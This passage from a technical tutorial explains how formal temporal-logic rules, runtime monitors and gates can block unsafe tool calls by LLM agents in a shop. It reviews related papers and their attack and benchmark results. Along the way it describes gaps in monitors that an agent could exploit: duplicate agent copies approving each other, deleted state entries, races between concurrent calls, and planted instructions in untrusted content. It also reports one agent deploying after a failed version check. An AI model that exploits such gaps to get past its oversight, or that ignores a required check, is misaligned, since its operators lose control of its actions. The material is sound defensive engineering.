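The rule G(*refund* → O *approve*) looks right until the shop has two customers. The approval agent approves a refund of order 12, the refund agent pays back order 17, and the rule holds, because an approval did come first. The rule has to name its object:

G ∀o(*refund*(o) → O *approve*(o))

The quantifier ∀o means "for every order o", and ∃ means "there is". The formulas above leave out ∀o, as people often do, but it applies to them too. Quantifiers let a rule compare values from different events. For example, a rule can require an approval for this order, for at least this amount, from some other agent. Without quantifiers, the shop would need a separate formula for each order.

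Published rules sometimes omit the object a proposition refers to. In an example from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a home assistant gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without anyone's consent. The rule for this case names the guest in the grant, but its consent proposition has no argument. The rule gives the right verdict on that record, but in a household with two guests, consent for the first would also allow a grant to the second.

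Kamath and colleagues specify the object more carefully in their rule for looking up an order. Before the agent fetches the order's details, it must have successfully looked up the customer's user ID by email, and that ID must belong to the order's owner. Without the ownership condition, anyone who had proved their own identity could read a stranger's order. The policy also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode, but the formula includes only the email search, so by itself it would block a customer who had used the other method.

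A "for every" formula is automatically true when the set it quantifies over is empty. Elkoussy and Perez extract this set from the trace, for example every file name in an answer, and then check the formula for each member. Suppose the shop requires every order number in an outgoing email to appear in the customer's account. If the program that looks for order numbers fails to recognise "no. 17", the set is empty and the email passes.

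### A catalogue of common rules

Most of the shop's requirements fit a few patterns. In the table, x and y are agents, k is a customer and c is the number of a call.

| Plain reading | Formula | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A refund needs an earlier approval of the same order | G(*refund*(o) → O *approve*(o)) | leaving out o |
| The approval still stands | G(*refund*(o) → (¬*revoke*(o) S *approve*(o))) | writing O *approve*(o) ∧ ¬O *revoke*(o) |
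| Each approval covers one refund | G(*refund*(o) → Y((¬*refund*(o) ∧ ¬*revoke*(o)) S *approve*(o))) | leaving out Y |
| The approver is a different agent from the one making the refund | G(*refund*(o, x) → ∃y(y ≠ x ∧ O *approve*(o, y))) | writing ¬O *approve*(o, x) |
| No customer gets more than three refunds in 24 hours | G(the number of calls c with O[0,24h] *refund*(k, c) is at most 3) | starting again from zero at midnight |
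| After every refund, the customer gets a message | G(*refund*(o) → F *notify*(o)) | setting no deadline |

The wrong version of the second rule requires that an approval has happened and a revocation hasn't. Suppose the approval agent approves the refund of order 17, withdraws its approval because the photo of the crack is blurred, and approves again when a better photo arrives. The wrong version blocks the refund permanently, because the revocation stays in the trace. The version with S checks only for revocations since the latest approval, so it allows the refund.

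An approval can also be used twice if nobody revokes it. For example, the refund agent might pay €60, lose track and pay €60 again. The third rule prevents this by requiring that no refund has followed the approval. The rule uses Y to check the trace as it stood just before the current event. Without Y, it would count the refund being checked as one that had already followed the approval, and so would forbid every refund. Testing a single run with a permitted refund would reveal this mistake, but testing only forbidden runs would not.

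The wrong version of the rule about different agents requires only that the agent making the refund didn't approve it, so a refund that nobody approved also satisfies it. Even the right version depends on what counts as a different agent. If a developer starts two copies of the refund agent under different names, one copy can approve the other's refunds and still satisfy the formula. The shop can avoid this by writing the rule in terms of roles and requiring approval from the approval agent.

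The refund limit applies to each customer, while the other rules apply to each order. The record for order 17 has no customer field, so the orchestrator must look up the order's customer and count refunds across all of that customer's orders. A monitor that keeps a separate trace for each order would never count past one for a customer who asks for one refund on each of four orders.

### Time limits and counts

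A time window on an operator limits the period it covers. O[0,24h] p means that p holds now or held at some moment in the past 24 hours. If approvals expire after a day, the rule that a refund needs an approval becomes G(*refund*(o) → O[0,24h] *approve*(o)). A logic with such windows is called metric, and one with quantifiers over data is called first-order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses a logic with both.

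In one of its examples, a compressor in a building may start only if the damper in the same zone has opened within the past three hours. In one invented log, a damper opens at hour 10 and the compressor starts at hour 14. The order and zone are correct, but the monitor reports a violation because the damper opened four hours earlier. Another rule allows a device to operate at most twice within six hours, so operations at hours 0, 2 and 5 break it at hour 5.

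The counting rule gives each operation its own number because the formula counts distinct values. The shop's rule needs the same precaution. If it counted refund amounts instead of call numbers, two refunds of €60 would count as one. The endpoints of the time window matter too. The paper describes its consent rule as requiring consent less than 24 hours old, but the window [0,24] also admits consent exactly 24 hours old. The difference hardly matters with timestamps in seconds, but it could matter in a log that rounds to whole hours, as the paper's test logs do.

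Plain LTL can count to a fixed number without any of this. The formula

G ¬(*refund* ∧ Y O(*refund* ∧ Y O(*refund* ∧ Y O *refund*)))

forbids a fourth refund in the run. It has no way to separate customers or to forget last month's refunds, and a limit of 50 would take a very long formula.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, ordinary code does the arithmetic for the rules. It counts the calls so far and compares the count with the limit. The formula uses only the true-or-false result, as in G(*count* ≤ 3), which keeps it short. The code handles time since an event the same way, although the paper treats this as an addition outside its formal model. But each counter covers only one session, so a customer who used both the returns form and the chat could get three refunds through each. The shop could use this design if it kept a counter for each customer.

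Elkoussy and Perez offer a step limit, which requires one call to follow another within a given number of tool calls. This works for a single agent, but the shop's three agents write to one trace, so five steps might pass within a second on a busy afternoon.

### Why a gate needs rules about the past

The gate has to allow or block the call before it runs. A condition about the past can always be evaluated then, because the trace already contains everything it refers to, but a condition about the future may still be undecided.

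Many requirements can take either form. The language in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* has only operators that look forward, so its rule that a refund must follow a policy check is

(¬*refund* U *check*) ∨ G ¬*refund*

The second half is there for runs with no refund and no check, which U alone would reject. Looking back, the same rule is G(*refund* → O *check*), and the two formulas accept exactly the same runs. With an approval that someone can revoke, the forward version becomes clumsier. It needs the operator W, "weak until", which is U without the requirement that the second thing ever happens:

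(¬*refund* W *approve*) ∧ G(*revoke* → (¬*refund* W *approve*))

The first part covers the time before any approval, and the second covers the time after each revocation. The version with S does not need to treat these cases separately. By a standard result, any safety property expressible in LTL can be written as G followed by a condition on the past, so a gate that uses only rules of this form can still express every LTL safety property.

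Forward-looking formulas can be correct, and the next section explains how a monitor evaluates them, but they are easier to get wrong. The same paper has a rule against planted instructions, under which an agent that has read untrusted content must get a new confirmation before it sends anything. Its formula is (¬*send* U *confirm*) ∨ G ¬*send*, and the reading of untrusted content doesn't appear in it. An agent that has read nothing suspicious would still need a confirmation before its first message. After one confirmation at the start, it could send whatever it liked, even if it then read a poisoned email. Let *read* be true when the agent reads untrusted content. Then the requirement is

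G(*send* → ¬(¬*confirm* S *read*))

which has the same form as the cancellation reading. At every message, no untrusted reading may still be waiting for its confirmation.

Negation can also turn a rule about the past into one about the future. "Every refund comes after an approval" concerns what happened before each refund. Its negation, "some refund has no earlier approval", requires such a refund to happen at some point. Kamath and colleagues' system therefore doesn't allow negated rules of this type to refer to a tool's output or to stored data, such as the owner of an order, because the rules could then depend on values that don't exist yet.

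Obligations are harder for a gate to enforce. Under G(*refund*(o) → F *notify*(o)), no action ever violates the rule, because the message can always come later, so the gate never blocks anything. The shop can deal with this in four ways.

It could require the message to be the next action by using X instead of F. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* supports this by rejecting any other action the agent proposes next. That works for one agent's trace, but in the shop's common trace, the next event might well be a replacement for another customer's toaster.

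It could wait until the end of the session. The system in the same paper then reminds the agent of any required actions it hasn't taken, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't take them. But an order has no clear last event, because the customer may write again next week.

A rule with a deadline works better. The rule G ¬(¬*notify*(o) S[>24h] *refund*(o)) means there is never a refund more than 24 hours old with no message since. But the monitor evaluates the rule only when an event arrives, so a deadline missed while no events are arriving would go unnoticed. The orchestrator should therefore add a timer event to the trace every few minutes.

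Finally, the shop could attach the obligation to a later action that the gate controls. Agents close each case with a tool call, so the shop can write

G(*close*(o) → ¬(¬*notify*(o) S *refund*(o)))

An agent can then close the case only if the customer has received her message. This version is the most useful for a gate, because the gate can refuse the attempt to close the case. The rule doesn't help if the agent never tries to close the case, so the shop should keep the deadline as well.

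### What the environment supplies and what the agent owes

If a refund goes wrong, the shop also needs to know which agent was at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* uses the *assume-guarantee contract* from systems engineering for this. The assumption states what the agent's environment must provide, and the guarantee states what the agent must do if the environment provides it. A run satisfies the contract if it satisfies the formula "assumption → guarantee".

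The environment includes everything the agent doesn't decide for itself, such as tool results, the user's messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. An assumption may mention only the environment, while a guarantee may also mention the agent's own actions.

The refund agent's contract could look like this, where a is the amount of the refund and b the amount approved:

- Assumption: G(*approve*(o, b) → b ≤ *price*(o)). Nobody approves more than the customer paid.
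- Guarantee: G(*refund*(o, a) → ∃b(b ≥ a ∧ (¬*revoke*(o) S *approve*(o, b)))). Every refund stays within an approval that still stands.

Suppose the approval agent mistakenly approves €600 for the €60 kettle, and the refund agent pays €600. The assumption is false, so the refund agent has kept its contract. The approval agent is at fault, and it should have the same formula as one of its guarantees. The shop has still lost €540. A contract can assign responsibility for a loss without preventing it, so the shop also needs its plain rule that no refund exceeds the price. The system in the paper adds protection by stopping when either an assumption or a guarantee fails. It can hold back an incoming message that breaks an assumption, so the €600 approval would never reach the refund agent.

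Putting a condition on the wrong side of the arrow can make a rule ineffective. Suppose refunds require approval, and someone writes "an approval will come", F *approve*(o), as an assumption. If no approval ever comes, the assumption is false, so the contract holds whatever the agent does, even if it pays the refund. The need for an approval belongs in the guarantee, where a refund triggers the check.

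The whole-run reading of "never both" divides into two guarantees. The refund agent must not issue a refund after a replacement, and the replacement agent must not send a replacement after a refund. If both actions happen, the agent that acted second broke its guarantee. Neither agent can check its own guarantee, because each one also depends on the other agent's actions, so the orchestrator has to check both. The paper leaves the systematic combination of contracts for several agents to future work.

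### One rule in three notations

Take the rule that a refund needs an earlier approval of the same order for at least the same amount. In LTL with quantifiers it is

G ∀o ∀a(*refund*(o, a) → ∃b(b ≥ a ∧ O *approve*(o, b)))

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, has a rule language with named patterns in place of temporal operators. There the rule would be:

```
before(
  refund(order_id=o1, amount=a1), True,
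  approve(order_id=o2, amount=a2),
  o1 == o2 && a2 >= a1
)
```

The call under control comes first, followed by a condition on when the rule applies (here always), the call that must have happened earlier, and a condition linking the two. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Their own example asks the user to confirm a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. The shop's rule would be:

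```
rule @refund_needs_approval
trigger refund
check
  !has_matching_approval
enforce
  stop
end
```

This is the easiest of the three to read, but only because the difficult part is in a separate function. The language has no temporal operators, so the shop's programmers must write has_matching_approval themselves to search the record for an approval of the right order and amount. Agent-C includes the comparison of order numbers in the rule, but here a manager who reviews the rule can't tell whether the function makes that comparison.

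Agent-C's patterns have limits too. Its before rule cannot set a condition on the steps between the two calls, so it cannot directly express "and nobody has revoked the approval since". The shop would have to provide a function that checks whether the approval is still valid, and the rule would depend on that function, as in AgentSpec.

Chains of before rules can also require too much, as Kamath and colleagues point out. Suppose the shop wants the customer identified, then an approval, then the refund. If one before rule requires an approval before the refund and another requires an identification before the approval, the second rule applies to every approval, including one that never leads to a refund. The formula G(*refund*(o) → O(*approve*(o) ∧ O *identify*(o))) restricts only refunds. Agent-C also has a pattern called Seq for calls in a fixed order, but Seq requires the calls to happen,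 so a run without a refund would break the rule.

Elkoussy and Perez also have a pattern called Before, but its arguments go in the opposite order from Agent-C's. The earlier call comes first, so the shop would write Before(approve, refund). Someone who kept Agent-C's order would require the refund to come before the approval. This version of Before compares only the first use of each tool, regardless of order number, and is false if either tool is never used. A run in which the approval agent approves a refund and the customer then decides to keep the kettle would therefore count as a violation.

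## Turning a rule into a monitor

Under the whole-run reading that the shop chose, an order may have a refund or a replacement but never both, however far apart they come. A monitor for this rule only has to store two bits for each order, one for whether it has had a refund and one for whether it has had a replacement, so it doesn't have to keep the trace.

### The shop's ban, compiled by hand

The monitor has four states, one for each combination of two bits. Every order starts in the state "neither", and only two kinds of event can change its state.

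| Current state | State after *refund* | State after *replace* |
|---|---|---|
| neither | refunded | replaced |
| refunded | refunded | broken |
| replaced | broken | replaced |
| broken | broken | broken |

In the following trace, every event is a confirmed result, and the monitor only observes.

| Event | Order 17 | Order 18 | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *approve*(17) | neither | neither | no |
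| 2. *replace*(17) | replaced | neither | no |
| 3. *replace*(18) | replaced | replaced | no |
| 4. *refund*(17) | broken | replaced | yes |

The monitor reports a violation at event 4. If all orders shared one pair of bits, a refund of order 19 at that point would also count as a violation, even though order 19 never had a replacement.

At the gate, the orchestrator looks up the next state before it runs the call. For event 4 the table leads to "broken", so the orchestrator refuses the refund and leaves order 17 in "replaced". A refused call must not change the state. If a monitor reads attempts instead of completed actions, Ferrando explains, a refused attempt moves it into a violation state that it can never leave, and a gate that blocks in that state will also refuse later calls that are acceptable. Resetting the monitor after each refusal isn't safe, because order 17 would go back to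 "neither", erasing the record of the replacement, and the refund agent's next attempt would succeed.

The same method works when the shop adds store credit, repairs and other remedies that exclude one another. With n such actions, n bits have 2ⁿ combinations, but every combination of two or more actions is a violation, so the monitor can treat all of these as the single state "broken". It then has n + 2 states: one for no action, one for each of the n actions, and "broken". Writing a separate rule for each pair of actions would take n(n−1)/2 rules. With ten remedies, one monitor with 12 states replaces 45 rules. It can't have fewer states, because a refund is harmless in the state "refunded" but a violation in every state that stands for a different remedy.

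### Generating the monitor from the formula

Rules that look back are the easiest to compile, because the value of a past operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier:

- O p now = p now, or O p one step ago
- p S q now = q now, or both p now and p S q one step ago
- Y p now = p one step ago

The monitor stores one bit for each operator in the formula. All three bits are false before the first event, and the monitor updates them at every event, starting with the innermost operator. If the approval agent approves a refund, revokes the approval and approves again before the refund agent pays, the bit for ¬*revoke* S *approve* is true, false, true and true after these four events. The work per event depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the trace.

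To check a time window, the monitor stores a timestamp instead of the bit. For O[0,24h] *approve*, this is the time of the latest approval. For the limit of three refunds in 24 hours, the monitor stores the times of the customer's last three refunds, and the gate refuses a fourth if all three fall within the past 24 hours. These recurrences suit a gate well because nearly all the shop's rules have the form G followed by a condition on the past.

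Formulas with forward operators need a different construction, and Bauer and colleagues give one that uses finite automata. It starts with two formulas, the rule and its negation. A standard translation turns each into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite runs. For every state of each automaton, the construction then tests whether any acceptable infinite run starts there. This reveals, for any finite trace, whether it can still continue into a run that satisfies the rule, and whether it can still continue into one that violates it. Running the two automata side by side gives the verdict:

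- If no continuation satisfies the rule, it is broken for certain.
- If no continuation violates the rule, it is kept for certain.
- Otherwise, it is undecided.

Merging equivalent states then produces the smallest deterministic monitor for the rule. For ¬*refund* U *approve*, this monitor has three states. It starts in "undecided", moves to "kept" on an approval, and moves to "broken" on a refund before any approval.

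In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on the 97 usable LTL formulas in a well-known collection of specification patterns from real projects. For the 54 that a monitor could usefully check, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. The automaton reads only yes-or-no propositions, so the shop would run a separate copy for each order.

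After each event, a rewriting monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy, so it needs no precomputed states. Under G(*refund* → F *notify*), a refund leaves F *notify* ∧ G(*refund* → F *notify*), and a notice then removes the F *notify*. This is easy to program, and staff can read the formula to see what an agent still has to do. But the monitor has to simplify the formula as it goes, or a thousand refunds will leave a thousand copies of F *notify*.

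It can also miss contradictions. Suppose the shop promises never to write again to customers who opt out of messages. If a customer opts out and then gets a refund, the remaining formula contains both F *notify* and G ¬*notify*. No continuation can satisfy both, but a program that simplifies each part separately keeps both and reports "undecided" indefinitely. The automaton for the combined rules reports the violation at the refund. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues show that some monitors that work from the wording of a formula never detect a violation of G(p ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G p.

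First-order monitors such as MonPoly handle order numbers and other data directly. To check that each refund has an earlier approval of the same order, the monitor keeps a table of approved orders. At each event, it searches for order numbers that break the rule and reports every o for which *refund*(o) ∧ ¬O *approve*(o) is true. The search must have a finite answer, so MonPoly accepts only formulas in a restricted form, and a rule may need rearranging to fit. For example, "orders without an approval" would include every number the shop has never used, but "orders with a refund now and no approval" is a short list. First-order monitors suit rules that relate several pieces of data, such as customer, order and amount, and the shop doesn't have to manage a separate monitor for each order.

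In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) used MonPoly to check a monitor they had written. Their agents plan simulated medical evacuations, and one rule requires an aircraft with an urgent casualty to launch within an hour of the report. Over 18 traces, both monitors reported violations at the same six points. DejaVu, another first-order monitor, found five and missed a late launch because the version they used has no time windows.

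They also describe a mistake that produces no error message. One tool call can make several facts true at once, for instance that a record has a new location and that a channel is open. If the logging software enters these facts as successive steps, events appear further apart in the log than they were, and the time limits in the rules become wrong.

### Asking a solver about the recorded trace

*VIGIL* compiles each rule into a problem for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. It lists the recorded events as facts, with each call's action, arguments, output, and whether it succeeded. It then adds the rule as one condition per event. Because the trace is finite, "some earlier event" becomes a finite list of alternatives, and no temporal operators remain.

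Take the trace *approve*(12), *refund*(17) and the rule that a refund needs an earlier approval of the same order. The condition on event 2 is that event 1 must be an approval with the same order number. The facts give 12 and 17, so they contradict the condition, and the run has broken the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Each condition belongs to one event, so the system can name the refund as the call to block. (Agent-C uses a solver even earlier, while the model is still writing the call.)

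VIGIL's rules come from the documentation of *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A language model drafts the rules in a small policy language, and ordinary code does the rest. The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs they had labelled by hand, and gave the other systems the same policies.

| System | Violating runs found (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
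|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The test favours VIGIL in two ways. The researchers kept a violating run only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace, which is the evidence VIGIL uses. They also gave AgentSpec and Progent no memory of earlier events, although a programmer can add a function to AgentSpec that searches the record, like the shop's has_matching_approval. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the language-model judge scored almost the same. The results are good evidence that checks need access to earlier events when the rules depend on them, but they don't show that a solver is the best way to provide that access.

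VIGIL's errors illustrate two general problems. It missed a run where a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, because both steps happened inside the script and never appeared as events. It also raised a false alarm when an agent moved a single calendar entry. The documentation restricted bulk changes, but the language model left out the word "bulk" when it drafted the rule.

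The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills published by companies. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if the command-line tool was older than a certain version. The agent's check didn't confirm that the tool was recent enough, but the agent deployed the software anyway.

Processing a trace took 4.38 seconds on average, including 4.05 for the language model's drafting and 0.27 for the solver. A shop that has already written its rules would need only the solver, but 0.27 seconds is still slow compared with a table lookup. Kekatos and colleagues measured about five millionths of a second per event for their monitors, although with different hardware and rules. A solver is most useful where rules change often or compare many values, and where staff need to know which event was at fault. The shop's gate doesn't need a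 solver, though the shop could use one for audits.

### What a check of the current state leaves out

A solver can also check an action without a trace. *SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls household and industrial devices from instructions in plain language. A language model turns each instruction into a formula that looks like LTL, and the system then deletes the operators G, F, X and U. This leaves a rule about the present, such as "if the robot arm is holding an item, the belt moves forward". The system reads the state of the devices once and uses the solver to check whether the proposed action is consistent with the rules in that state. If another rule stops the belt whenever there is an obstacle, and the sensors detect one, the solver finds a contradiction and the belt stays still.

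Deleting the operators removes most of what the shop's rules express. F *approve* and G *approve* both become *approve*, so "sooner or later" and "always" mean the same thing. G(*refund* → F *notify*) becomes *refund* → *notify*, which requires the message to be sent in the same state as the refund. The current state doesn't show whether an approval came before or after a refund, unless some field records it.

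A solver could still check the shop's ban without temporal operators if the state included the two bits from the hand-built monitor, because "not both refunded and replaced" would then be a condition on the present. Checking the current state is enough once a monitor has summarised the relevant history in it.

Ashfaq and colleagues state that their system doesn't establish correctness over traces. It also doesn't reread the devices between the actions of one goal, and it skips the solver for rules that trigger several actions. On eight simulated tasks, the system carried out every required action, while the calls made by a language model that controlled the devices directly were as little as 13% similar to the expected sequence. But the set of safety constraints was empty in these tests, so the results show that the system triggers the right actions, not that it prevents dangerous ones.

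### Verdicts on an unfinished run

The monitor has to give a verdict while the run is in progress. Here are its verdicts on three rules as four events happen to order 17.

| Event | ¬*refund* U *approve* | Never both | Every refund is followed by a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *approve* | kept for certain | undecided | undecided |
| *refund* | kept for certain | undecided | undecided |
| *notify* | kept for certain | undecided | undecided |
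| *replace* | kept for certain | broken for certain | undecided |

As long as more events may arrive, the monitor can't conclude that the ban has been kept. For a safety property like this one, "undecided" means that no event has violated it so far, so a gate can let the call through.

No finite trace can refute the notice rule, G(*refund* → F *notify*), because the missing notices can still come, or confirm it, because any trace can continue with a refund and no further notices. The rule's smallest monitor therefore has a single state that always gives the verdict "undecided". Bauer and colleagues call such formulas *non-monitorable*. Of their 97 pattern formulas, 43 were non-monitorable (a later passage in the paper gives 44).

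The 24-hour deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a finite trace can show that it was violated. The rule can also be judged when the session ends, because no further events can follow. VIGIL judges open obligations at that point. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system whose agents finish a task by making a call named done. The system blocks this call while the task is incomplete, much as the shop refuses to close a case before the customer has her notice.

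Monitorable rules are not all safety properties. Suppose every event in a complaint records whether a person or an agent is handling it, and the shop requires that one of them handles it until someone closes it, or else that a person handles it forever:

((*person* ∨ *agent*) U *closed*) ∨ G *person*

The monitor reports the rule as kept when the complaint is closed and as broken when an event occurs with nobody in charge. A definite verdict therefore always remains possible, but it may never come. If agents pass the complaint around forever, they break the rule without failing at any particular moment, and the monitor gives the same output as it would if a person handled the complaint forever. Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this form to refute the common belief that monitoring works only for safety properties.

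"Undecided" is also too coarse for the shop's staff, who want to know which customers are still waiting for a notice. A four-valued logic, RV-LTL, splits this verdict into "presumably kept" and "presumably broken". After a refund with no notice, the rule is presumably broken, and once the notice goes out, it is presumably kept again. The monitor can therefore list the open obligations, even though it can't settle the rule.

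Kekatos and colleagues use the same four values for a different kind of uncertainty. In their system, "presumably" means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, such as a keyword match in free text. When the system refused only definite violations, one of nine test attacks succeeded. When it also refused presumed violations, none did. All their rules concern the past or the present, so "presumably" can't also mean that a later event might change the verdict. The shop also has obligations, which later events can fulfil, so it would have to record the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A notice that hasn't gone out yet needs to be sent, but if a program may have misread a notice, someone should check the text.

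### How long to keep an entry

The orchestrator stores each order's monitor as an entry in a table. An order without an entry is in the state "neither", so the orchestrator creates the entry only when the first refund or replacement goes through. A million entries of two bits each take up 250 kilobytes, plus a few megabytes for the order numbers.

In Ferrando's experiments, agents handle technical incidents and may send a report on an incident only after an approval for that same incident. In a scripted test with six unacceptable reports and two acceptable ones, a monitor with separate state for each incident, combined with a check of the reports' content, made the right decision on all eight. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the events, the monitor could no longer tell incidents apart, and an approval for one let through a report on another. When he restored the identifier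 but withheld the approval events, the monitor blocked both acceptable reports.

The orchestrator may delete an entry when its loss can't change any later verdict. It can delete a 24-hour approval once it expires, because an expired approval has the same effect as none. The ban has no time limit, so the orchestrator must keep its entries for as long as an agent could still get a refund or a replacement through the gate.

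Suppose a nightly job deletes all entries after 30 days. The shop sends the new kettle on 1 March, and the customer asks for a refund on 10 April. The gate finds no entry for order 17, treats the order as "neither" and permits the refund without an error message. If the job deletes an approval too early, the gate refuses an acceptable refund, and the shop will probably hear about it from the customer. If the shop keeps approvals and revocations in separate tables and deletes the revocations first, withdrawn approvals become valid again.

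The shop could safely delete old entries if the gate refused every refund or replacement of an order more than, say, two years old. The gate can check an order's date in the order database, without using the entry. The table takes up so little space that there's hardly any reason to delete entries sooner. If the orchestrator crashes, it can rebuild the table by replaying the trace, as long as the trace goes back far enough.

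### Whether one formalism can serve all rules

Elkoussy and Perez use one language both to score recorded runs and to enforce rules on live ones, so nobody has to keep two versions of a rule consistent. But some requirements are awkward to express in any one logic.

*SoK* gives the example of an error rate over a rolling window. A rule such as "at most 2% of the last thousand refunds went to the wrong account" requires arithmetic, which LTL doesn't have. Encoding the count in yes-or-no propositions is possible, but a first-order logic that can count and add, or a language for computing on streams of numbers, is more natural.

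Kekatos and colleagues have a rule that a patient's record must not be able to reach an unauthorised computer through any chain of open channels. They show that no single formula in MonPoly's logic expresses this rule for networks of every size. Someone could list all the paths in a small, fixed network, but the list would be out of date as soon as an agent opened a new channel. They therefore use a graph search for this rule, alongside a temporal monitor for rules about order and time and a third monitor for free text. In their nine test attacks on the evacuation agent, each monitor alone let seven succeed, the best pair let three succeed, and all three together stopped every attack. The researchers designed the attacks to exercise these three kinds of rule, so the finding that all three monitors are needed partly reflects the design of the test.

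Ferrando's main experiment has the same limitation. He combined a temporal monitor, which checked approvals and checkpoints, with ordinary code that checked the destination and text of outgoing reports. In scripted runs, all six unsafe requests went through with no monitor, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. Neither monitor blocked any of the 28 safe requests. The experiment shows that monitors of different types can share a gate, but not how often real agents would make unsafe requests. Each monitor receives only the fields it needs, and a small adapter translates its verdict into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error". The gate blocks the call if any mandatory monitor rejects it.

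The choice of fields can change what a rule means. Ferrando's temporal monitor requires an approval within the last six steps and counts only the events it receives. If someone filters out routine diagnostic events to save time, an old approval will appear more recent than it is.

The shop can manage with simple tools. Recurrences cover the ban and the approval rules, stored timestamps cover the refund limit and the deadline for notices, and a line of ordinary code compares each refund with the price. The shop could then run MonPoly over the recorded trace every night, using formulas that someone else has written from the same requirements. If MonPoly and the gate disagree, either the gate's code or one of the formulas is wrong.

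## Checking agents that act at the same time

The shop's gate changes the state of order 17 only after a refund or replacement has gone through, so a second call can pass the gate while the first action is still running. Suppose each check takes 1 millisecond (ms) and each action takes 400 ms.

| Time | What happens | State of order 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The refund agent proposes a refund | neither |
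| 1 ms | The gate permits it, and the payment starts | neither |
| 3 ms | The replacement agent proposes to send a new kettle | neither |
| 4 ms | The gate permits it, and the dispatch starts | neither |
| 401 ms | The payment system confirms the refund | refunded |
| 404 ms | The warehouse confirms the replacement | broken |

The monitor correctly accepted the replacement at 3 ms, when the record held no refund, and correctly reported a violation at 404 ms. The two checks didn't overlap, so running them one at a time wouldn't have helped. Faster checks wouldn't help much either, because the payment takes 400 ms and any replacement an agent proposes during that time will pass.

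Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes how it also occurs when agents call tools, since the state an agent used for its plan may have changed by the time the action takes effect.

Shared budgets have the same problem. Suppose several agents share 100,000 dollars and have spent 70,000. Two of them each propose a purchase of 20,000 at nearly the same moment. The gate adds each purchase to the recorded 70,000, gets 90,000 both times and permits both, which brings the total to 110,000. The agents overspend even though the gate has a complete record of finished purchases, unlike in Sterling's earlier example, where each agent had information only about its own spending.

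### Reserving before acting

The remedy is to count an action from the moment the gate permits it. A *reservation* is an entry that the gate makes at that moment, so that later checks include the action before it has finished. Each call then goes through three steps:

1. **Check and reserve.** The gate tests the rule against all confirmed actions and all open reservations. If the call passes, the gate enters a reservation for it.
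2. **Run the action.**
3. **Confirm or release.** If the action succeeds, the reservation becomes a confirmed action. If it has definitely failed, the gate deletes the reservation.

In the example, the gate reserves the refund at 1 ms. When the replacement agent makes its proposal at 3 ms, the gate finds the reservation and refuses.

The gate must check and reserve in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if the proposals came half a millisecond apart, the gate could check both before reserving either. A lock on the order's entry prevents this, because only the process that holds the lock may read or change the entry. The gate needs to hold the lock only for the 1 ms of the check, not for the 400 ms of the action.

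For a budget, let L be the limit, C the confirmed spending and R the sum of all open reservations. The gate permits a purchase of amount a only if

C + R + a ≤ L

The first purchase passes, because 70,000 + 0 + 20,000 is 90,000. The second would bring the sum to 110,000, so the gate rejects it. Confirming a purchase moves its amount from R to C, and releasing it subtracts the amount from R, so C + R never exceeds L as long as no purchase costs more than its reservation.

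Reservations can cause a *false block*, the refusal of an action that was acceptable. This happens when the gate refuses a second purchase because of the reservation for the first, and the first then fails, so there was room for the second. The agent can propose the second purchase again once the gate has released the reservation.

One refund may need several reservations. The refund of order 17 rules out a replacement, uses up approval 31 and counts towards the customer's limit of three refunds in 24 hours. Locking only the order doesn't protect that limit, because if the customer has already had two refunds in that period, the gate could check refunds of orders 17 and 18 at the same time and permit both, giving her four. The gate therefore has to lock the customer's entry too, then make all the reservations or none. It should also take the locks in a fixed sequence, or two checks could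 each wait forever for a lock that the other holds.

An approval can also change while the action is running. If the approval agent withdraws approval 31 at 200 ms, the trace will show a refund after a revocation, and the monitor will report a violation even though the approval was valid when the payment started. The shop can avoid this by using *start_refund* instead of *refund* in the rule.

### When an action fails, hangs or happens twice

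A clear failure is easy to handle. If the payment system reports that it rejected the refund and moved no money, the gate releases the reservation and the replacement agent may try again.

If the connection drops, the outcome is unknown, and the gate can be wrong in two ways:

| Gate's choice | If no money went out | If the money went out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservation | the customer waits longer for a solution | correct |
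| Release the reservation | correct | the customer can get a refund and a kettle |

When a call's outcome is unknown, the gate must keep the reservation until there is evidence either way. An unnecessary reservation does limited harm, because the gate can release it as soon as someone finds out what happened, while a kettle that has left the warehouse is much harder to get back. The orchestrator can query the payment system about call 208 and, if it gets no answer, pass the case to a person.

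Reservations should not have a time limit. If they expired after ten minutes, a replacement proposed in the eleventh minute would pass the check whether or not the customer had received her money. For the same reason, a 20,000-dollar purchase whose outcome is uncertain has to stay in the budget's reserved sum.

*Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime that records an end event for every call it starts, whether the call completes, fails or is cancelled. This makes it easy to find reservations that nobody has settled. But a cancelled call may already have taken effect, so the shop should treat "cancelled" as an unknown outcome unless the tool confirms that nothing happened.

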